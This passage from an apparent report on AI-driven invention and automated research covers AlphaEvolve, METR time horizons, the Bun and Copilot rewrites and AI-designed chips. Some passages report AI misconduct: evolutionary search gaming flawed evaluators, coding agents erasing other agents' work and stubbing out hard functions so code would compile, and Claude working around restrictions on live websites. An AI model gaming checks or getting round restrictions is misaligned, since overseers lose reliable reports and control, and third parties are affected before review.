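The evidence of progress is stronger for research judgment, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on real sessions in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

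Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't mean that the model had better judgment than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the human's next step was strong, models won only about 20% of the time. A model that scored 64% on the first kind of moment and 20% on the second would beat the researchers more than half the time only if they were about to go wrong in over two-thirds of all cases. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, but with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

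In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with people more directly. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts. A model or an expert chose the experiments, and the same coding agent always carried them out, so programming skill made little difference. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a more recent Nvidia chip. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" would be 2.

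The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $280 per run, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has not accelerated. It has doubled about every 15 months, so models have recently improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in the quality of their final results.

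The tasks in TasteVal were fixed, so the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to choose a problem. They also came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that because they could be due to luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

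Models do worse when they have to judge a project in advance. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research, and kept 92 pairs in which the raters clearly preferred one. Other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten points, and the researchers' preferences may be wrong, because nobody carried out the proposals. But the result fits with TasteVal's. Agents are good at choosing experiments when each one returns a score they can learn from, but there is no such score when choosing which project to start.

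### Does recombination count as invention?

Many human inventions recombine existing things. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before travellers could buy a suitcase with wheels. Koza's patented controllers also rearranged standard components. Liu and colleagues built IdeaScientist on a long-standing view in psychology that new ideas come from connecting existing knowledge in new ways.

TasteVal is one of the few studies to compare people and machines on this point. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to sort 540 of the AI submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Of the human experts' submissions,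 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. The experts had only 40 hours of computing, which is too little for a fair test of whether they could invent a new part, but the absence of invented parts still can't count against the models alone.

If an invention is something new that works and serves a purpose, a recombination can qualify. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 45.3% of the designs matched a human method, so they fail the test of being new. The others differed from every human method the team collected, although some may match a method outside that collection. Most fell short of the best human result, so their weakness was usually performance rather than novelty. If a wheeled suitcase is called an invention, an equally useful combination found by a machine should be called one too.

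A harder question is how far recombination can go without new parts. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could produce most progress without ever having such an idea. Jaffe and Sherburn are more cautious and expect that progress on their tasks may slow if further gains require novel ideas. How far recombination can go depends largely on whether successful combinations can become parts of later ones, as a microprocessor combines transistors and then becomes part of a computer. The agents in these two studies had a day or a few days for each attempt and started afresh every time, so the attempts were too short to show whether their designs would accumulate in this way.

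## Evolving programs against an automatic score

Designs can accumulate if a system saves the good ones and starts each new attempt from them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this with computer programs. It runs an evolutionary search like John Koza's, except that language models write the variants. Google has since used some of the results in its data centers, chips and the training of its Gemini models. In each case people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided whether to use the results.

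### How the loop works

The user supplies a program that already works, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers to maximize. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as examples.
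2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent. Each edit consists of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting child.
5. Promising children go into the database, where they can become parents.

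In short pseudocode:

```
database = {starting_program: evaluate(starting_program)}

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose(database)
    edits = gemini(instructions, examples, parent)
    child = apply(edits, parent)
    score = evaluate(child)
    if score is promising:
        database[child] = score

return the best program in database
```

Many copies of this loop run at once. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied most of the proposals and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. To save computing time, a user can require programs to pass easy tests before they are run on hard ones. The database also has to preserve variety, because a search that always edits the best program so far can get stuck. To preserve it, AlphaEvolve adapts two older techniques, evolving several populations separately and keeping the best program of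 each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Koza's crossover swapped branches without any information about what they did. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its edits are much more likely to make sense, and nobody has to write the rules for making variants. DeepMind had already combined a language model with evolutionary search in FunSearch, the 2023 forerunner of AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples.

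Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of evolved parents, the results got worse on both problems they tested. Using only a small model also worsened the results on the matrix problem described below.

### A scheduling rule, round by round

Google's data centers run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs processor cores and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free cores, those cores are stranded, because no job can use them. Borg uses a scoring rule to rank the machines that have room for a job, and AlphaEvolve's task was to improve that rule.

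Here is an invented miniature of the search. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free cores that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evaluator replays two days of work and counts how many jobs find a machine. Cores come before gigabytes in this table:

| | Free on each machine | Jobs, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 6/6, 8/4, 4/8 | 3/3, 2/4, 4/2, 3/3, 4/2, 2/4 |
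| Day 2 | 12/6, 4/8 | 2/4, 4/2, 2/4, 4/2, 4/2 |

The starting rule gives every machine the same score, so each job goes to the first machine with room. On day 1, the second job takes all the memory of the 8/4 machine and strands six cores. The search might then go like this:

| Round | Rule (highest score gets the job) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Same score for every machine | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 7 |
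| 1 | $c + m$ (tightest fit) | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 9 |
| 2 | $-(c + m)$ (most room) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 9 |
| 3 | $-(c + m + m/c + c/m)$ | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 11 |

In round 1, the model edits the starting rule to fill the tightest machine first. In round 2, it edits the starting rule again, this time to do the opposite. The two children have the same total but fail on different days, so both are worth keeping. In round 3, the rule from round 2 becomes the parent, and the model adds two terms for balance. Their sum, $m/c + c/m$, is smallest, at 2, when the job would take equal shares of the free cores and the free memory. The new rule therefore sends a job that needs a lot of memory to a machine with plenty of memory free, and all eleven jobs fit.

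The rule in the last row is the one AlphaEvolve found for Google. The real search started from the rule Borg was already using and scored candidates in a simulator fed with past workloads from Google's data centers. Engineers then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. After they installed it everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

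A bad rule could have wasted capacity, but it couldn't have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg lists the suitable machines first. Google preferred the evolved rule to a neural network trained for the same purpose because the rule performed better and engineers could read it, predict its behavior and debug it.

### Gemini's training and a record from 1969

Training a Gemini model involves multiplying enormous matrices, which are grids of numbers. The chip does this in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size, scoring each candidate by its measured running time on real chips. Google used half of the matrix shapes it had collected for the search and the other half to test the result. The rule made the multiplication software 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by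 1%, which implies that this software accounts for about a twentieth of the training time. Google put the rule into production, so Gemini models sped up the training of their successors. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of such feedback took months.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result also concerns matrices, but it reduces the number of multiplications needed. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in $7 \times 7 = 49$. AlphaEvolve found a 4×4 method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

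It found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a standard optimization program that looks for such methods, rather than by searching for one directly. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded every number to a whole or half number, so only exact methods counted. The successful program came from 15 successive changes, including a new way of adding noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards round values. Each change built on the ones before it, so this is a clear case of designs accumulating.

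Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but the method also works on blocks of a larger matrix, so the savings compound. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels of blocks give

$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 0.90,$$

or about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Additions and data movement also take time, so a computer would not necessarily run 10% faster.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems about finding the best possible object of some kind, such as the tightest packing of shapes. It matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

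In a 2025 chip-design result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google added the change to an upcoming TPU. But the software that later turns such designs into physical circuits had independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

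### Results from 2026

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a wider range of uses. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, wrote that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. He didn't say how much more efficient the circuit was.

AlphaEvolve also improved Spanner, one of Google's main databases. Spanner regularly merges and rewrites its stored files to keep them in order, so saving one kilobyte may require writing several. AlphaEvolve's new rules for merging files lowered the ratio of data written to data saved, called write amplification, by 20%. In genetics, AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects the errors of DNA sequencing machines. The new version made 30% fewer errors in detecting variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence.

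Google's figures come from several kinds of test, and a percentage from a simulation is weaker evidence than one from a working system:

| Result | Where it has been shown |
|---|---|
| 0.7% of computing resources recovered | In use, and measured after installation |
| 1% shorter Gemini training | In use |
| New TPU circuit | Built into the next generation of chips |
| 20% lower write amplification in Spanner | Reported for the database, without details of the test |
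| 30% fewer variant detection errors | In use at PacBio, which makes the sequencing machines |
| Quantum circuits with a tenth of the error | Experiments on Google's Willow quantum processor |
| Usable power-grid solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Simulation |

The last row is about a neural network that plans how much electricity each power station should produce. Over 88% of its plans now stay within the grid's physical limits, so operators would have fewer to repair by slower methods. Kohli and Vahdat write in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that AlphaEvolve "demonstrated the potential to stabilize power grids in simulations". Google does not name a grid operator among AlphaEvolve's users.

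In July 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all customers of its cloud service. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports results from early users. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse workers' walking routes by 10.4%, even though it had already optimized them heavily. The software company Kinaxis cut the running time of its forecasting programs by over 90%, but on benchmark datasets rather than in its customers' operations.

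A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to model how death rates rise with age. After about 500 evaluations, the search produced a formula that researchers had published in the 1990s. The laboratory describes this as an independent rediscovery, made without prior knowledge of the literature. But the Gemini models had probably been trained on that literature, so recall is at least as likely an explanation as independent rediscovery.

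Another result, on matrix multiplication, separates the machine's contribution from the people's. Multiplying two large $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ steps, where the school method gives an exponent of 3 and Strassen's gives 2.81. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven upper limit on $\omega$ from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers first reformulated the underlying optimization problem and wrote a program that could adjust 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, which lowered the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then refined the program and raised the total improvement to 0.000162, so it supplied about 40% of the total. The problem suits the method unusually well, because any solution that satisfies the constraints proves a valid limit.

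Google has also begun to replace tests with proofs. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of agents running on Gemini 4 and software that checks each result mathematically. The agents found a version of arcsin, a common routine in quantum algorithms, that is 290 times faster. According to らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), they also cut the computing cost of simulating a type of nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8. That cost is calculated from the number of qubits and operations a circuit needs, not measured on a quantum computer.

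### Open versions

When AlphaEvolve appeared, some researchers wanted to see it work outside DeepMind. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that Huan Sun of Ohio State University said she would stay sceptical until a broader community had tested such systems. Programmers soon built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, which show that the method doesn't depend on Google's models or computers.

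*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that can run on freely available models, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. In a comparison with AlphaEvolve and four other methods, *MLEvolve* (2026) had the best result on 11 of 15 mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's collection. The same agent had the worst average in Yang and colleagues' comparison with human AI designs, so success on one kind of problem does not reliably predict success on another.

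The search can also be cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten circle-packing records at a total cost of $28. The script keeps only the best program so far, rather than a database of varied programs, and calls a language model once per round to improve it. DeepMind's tests had shown that building on evolved programs helps, and the script still builds on one, but more elaborate methods for preserving variety may be unnecessary on problems like this. Some systems can also look up other people's work during the search. In one recorded step of *EvoDuet* (2026), which combines evolution with web searches, the agent retrieved material on circle packing from the code-sharing site GitHub and then raised its score from 2.6284 to 2.6317. Using existing work is a sensible way to solve a practical problem, but it makes it harder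 to tell how much of the improvement is new.

Some of the gains come from tuning settings rather than from new designs. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) evolved the software that arranges circuits on reconfigurable chips to shorten the longest signal delay. Changes to the code produced 62% of the improvement, and tuning the new code's settings produced the other 38%. Some of the code changes adapted previously published algorithms.

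### What people still do

AlphaEvolve automates the middle of the invention cycle. It proposes an idea, writes it as code, tests it and decides whether to keep it, and can repeat this thousands of times without help. A person first has to choose the problem and provide a working program to start from. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, and advised DeepMind on how to formulate them. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* warns that the system can't start from a description in ordinary language or from code that doesn't run.

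Writing the evaluator can take the most effort. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts worked for many months to discover the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Many of these requirements become clear only after early runs violate them. One practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) attributed almost all the published successes to very well designed environments for the search, although the language models get most of the attention.

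People then approve the result. Chip designers validated the TPU circuit, and engineers decided to install the scheduling rule. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director at the software company JetBrains, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." The same is true of Google's newer agent teams. In November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* presented results from mathematics, chemistry and software, and said that human experts had collaborated on all of them.

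Some of this work can be automated. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026), a separate system from the other one of that name, measured which functions in a large company's software took the most running time and sent those to the evolutionary search. It made seven functions 15 times faster on average. The system chose which functions to improve, but a person had already decided that speed was the problem.

### Why the score must be cheap and trustworthy

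Evolutionary search needs many evaluations. The retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts in about 200 rounds, which is few by AlphaEvolve's standards. Suppose the inventor of the jar opener evolved it the same way, scoring each version by whether people with arthritis were still using it after a month. Testing 200 versions one after another would take almost 17 years. She could recruit more volunteers and test many versions at once, but later designs build on earlier ones, so a chain of 15 successive changes, like the one that led to the 48 multiplications, would still take at least 15 months.

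The search also magnifies errors in the score. If an evaluator whose measurements vary randomly scores 6,000 equally good programs, the best score will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average purely by luck, and the search will pick that program. Repeating the measurement reduces this problem but takes more computation. A systematic flaw is worse, because repetition doesn't help and the search may favor programs that exploit it, which is called evaluator gaming. InfoQ gives the example of fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests don't catch.

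One solution is to use a quick check during the search and a thorough one at the end. When AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a central calculation in language models, by 32%, the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This works when the quick check is usually right and someone can do the thorough one.

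Simulators extend the method to some physical problems, as the power-grid result shows, but only as far as the simulation matches reality. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and they note that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity. A model could grade 200 jar openers in minutes, but only a trial with real users could show whether its grades were right.

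## Turning a design into working software or a chip

A coding agent can write a program from a description in ordinary language, whereas AlphaEvolve needs a working program to start from. In 2026, teams of these agents rewrote very large programs in days or months, while people chose the projects and approved the results. Agents also turned written specifications into finished layouts for processors, though the best-known ones have run only in simulation or on reprogrammable test chips.

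### From a goal to a program

Suppose the inventor of the jar opener wants a program that reads the files from her force gauge and works out which rubber cone needs the least effort. A coding agent would go through these steps:

1. **Plan.** It opens a few files to see their format and lists what the program has to do: read the numbers, average them for each cone and sort the averages.
2. **Write.** It writes the code.
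3. **Run.** The program stops with an error, because the gauge writes "12,5" where the code expects "12.5".
4. **Repair.** The agent reads the error message, changes how the program reads numbers and runs it again.
5. **Test.** It makes a small file with an answer that is easy to calculate by hand, and checks that the program gets it right.

The comma was easy to fix because it caused an error message. If the gauge had recorded one cone in pounds and the others in newtons, the program would have run without an error and made that cone look more than four times easier to use than it is. A test would catch this only if the agent had thought to include mixed units. Rahman and colleagues found the same dependence on outside feedback in real runs.

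### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of how far this loop can go is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, and takes an average of the successful times as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

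$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's estimate dates from |
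|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Winter 2025–26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | November 2026 |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is the source of the two Claude figures. Cotra works at METR and had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The latest figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months (*METR Time Horizons*).

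An agent with a week-long horizon is not reliable on week-long tasks, because it would fail about half of them. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for earlier models, $\beta$ is about 0.86. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about twelve minutes. The twelve-minute figure requires extrapolating the curve a long way, and METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. Of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

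The exact horizons are uncertain because timing people on long tasks is expensive. In the January version of METR's test (METR, 2026), 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

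Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

For invention, the bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. The human times are also those of a capable newcomer rather than someone who knows the project. Agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, so the November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is much closer to inventing than fixing a bug is. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable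 Tasks* (2026).

### Sixty-four agents and half a million lines

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory exactly once. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in doing this. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes, but switching meant rewriting 535,496 lines of Zig. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he thought this would take three engineers about a year by hand. With Claude, he did it in 11 days in May 2026.

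Sumner and Claude first talked for about three hours to work out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the answers down as a guide for the other agents. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed the translation, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the program would release the same memory twice, although the code had compiled without errors.

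None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents fixed them in parallel, with each group working on a different component. The agents then turned to Bun's tests, and 972 test files failed in the first full run. Two days later the number was down to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

Two minutes into the main translation, several agents were running commands that hid or erased other agents' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions that had produced such code and let the agents continue, rarely correcting it himself.

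The job is consistent with METR's figures, even though three engineer-years is far longer than a week, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Three engineer-years spread over 1,448 files is about four hours per file, well within the range of current agents. The files were not fully independent, which is why connecting them produced so many errors, but the compiler listed each error and the file it was in.

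Sumner chose the project, the language and the method, which was to translate line by line and leave improvements for later. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days, checked that the tests were really running, and decided to merge the code. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the project favourably. But Anthropic has relied on the new version in its own coding product since June.

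The new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2–5% faster in most tests. It also introduced 19 known faults, which have since been repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, a single line of the Zig program added a file to a list and checked the result. Rust treats the equivalent line as a check for developers only and leaves it out of the finished product, so the file was never added to the list.

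### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its coding assistant, Copilot. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that this produced 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub replaced one part at a time, rather than all at once as Bun did, and connected the new Rust code to the remaining TypeScript so it could keep releasing updates. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

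Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines, too many for a reviewer to read closely in one sitting, so much of the confidence in the result had to come from the tests.

### Why a rewrite is easier than an invention

Someone rewriting a program already has a working example of what they want. If an agent doesn't know what Bun should do with an unusual file, it can read the old code or run it. Bun's tests make more than a million checks. Because they are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, they worked on the new version without changes. In Chacon's *Grit*, agents rewrote Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the same way, until the new version passed all of the original's tests.

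These tests are an unusually good evaluator, and people spent years building them. Each one records a decision about how the program should behave, often made after a user reported a problem. The inventor of a new jar opener has no earlier version to compare it with, and may not learn that wet hands matter until the trial with volunteers. A rewrite also inherits the original program's mistakes. Bun's agents copied an error in the Zig code that would have written data just past the end of a list, and real projects then ran into it.

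### From a specification to a chip

Hardware has a similar sequence of steps, but mistakes cost much more. *Design Conductor* (2026), by Krishna, Krishna and Chin of the startup Verkor, says that a leading-edge chip typically takes 18 to 36 months and more than $400 million to bring to market. Sending a design to the factory, called tape-out, can cost tens of millions of dollars each time. Companies therefore often spend over half the budget on verification, which means checking before manufacture that the design does what it should.

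Design Conductor is Verkor's chip-design agent. In March 2026, Verkor reported that it had designed a processor called VerCore in 12 hours, from a specification of 219 words:

| Stage | What it produces | Who did it for VerCore |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of what the chip must do | People at Verkor |
| Circuit description | Code that defines the chip's logic | The agent |
| Verification | Evidence that the logic is correct | The agent, in simulation |
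| Layout | The position of every component and wire | The agent, using open-source tools |
| Manufacture | A physical chip | Nobody |
| Testing the chip | Measurements of speed, power and faults | Nobody |

The specification required a processor using RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor can carry out. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and built and tested each part separately. It then ran programs on a simulation of the whole processor and on Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and compared the results after every instruction. In one run, the third value VerCore stored was wrong. The agent traced the mistake to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and it carried that instruction out instead of discarding it. Spike supplied the right answer whenever the agent needed one, as the old program and its tests did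 for Bun.

Once the logic worked, the agent turned to speed. Each signal has to reach its destination before the next clock tick, so the slowest path limits the speed of the whole chip. The agent produced complete layouts for several versions, measured them and redesigned the slow parts. The best version ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz in the specification, and performed about as well as a budget laptop processor from 2011.

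The agent made mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid. It once assumed that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit, although a circuit's parts all operate at the same time. It used measurements to correct the error, but only after wasting work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* notes that even this fairly simple design took many tens of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

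The 219 words also included parts of the design itself. They called for a five-stage pipeline, which is a standard textbook arrangement, and a limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems. They expect those architects to take the most complex chips to tape-out in three to six months.

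Nobody has manufactured VerCore, as daily.dev confirms. Its layout can't be manufactured because it uses ASAP7, a model of a 7-nanometre process for research and teaching. Outsiders can do similar work. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu took a simple RISC-V processor to a finished layout on a single workstation with an ordinary AI subscription. Hsu also produced layouts for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, an older technology that factories use.

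### Closer to hardware

In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and other devices. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks, along with the software to run it. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The prototype works on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, which tests the logic on real hardware but not the final layout or its power use. It runs at 250 MHz, according to the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻. The company projects that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a comparable Nvidia chip if it were made with a Samsung factory process.

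Frostbite comes closer to being an invention, because the startup behind it says AI agents designed an entirely new processor architecture. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that, in tests before manufacture, it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned, the advantage fell to 3.83 times.

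Some chips designed with AI as an assistant have gone further than VerCore. Google built a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into its next TPUs, and OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to bring an AI chip called Jalapeño to tape-out, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). The companies' engineers were responsible for these designs, so the projects are weaker evidence than VerCore that AI can work autonomously, but better evidence that it is useful.

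### Letting agents act on live systems

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Coding agents are useful largely because they find ways past obstacles, so this problem is hard to separate from that skill. Bun's agents did something similar when they filled in difficult functions with placeholders, but they worked on a private copy of the code, where a reviewer could reject the change. On a live website, an agent's actions affect other people before anyone has reviewed them.

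An agent that deploys its own work therefore needs limits that it can't bypass through persuasion or code, such as accounts with few permissions and releases that are easy to reverse. Sumner faced a smaller version of this problem when Bun's more demanding tests risked overloading the computer. He wrote that the tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", and had the operating system restrict their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. A person can approve a software release and undo it if something goes wrong, but a company can't undo a tape-out, so it is a poor decision to leave to an agent whose designs no factory has yet made.

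## Building and testing physical inventions by machine

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Georgia described an agent that designed, built and tested a circuit board without anyone touching the equipment during the run. Most automated laboratories only vary the recipe of an experiment that people have already set up, and people keep the machines stocked and working.

### The loop of a self-driving laboratory

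In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. Suppose the inventor of the jar opener wanted a rubber with better grip. The loop would go like this:

1. A model proposes a rubber mixture and a curing temperature.
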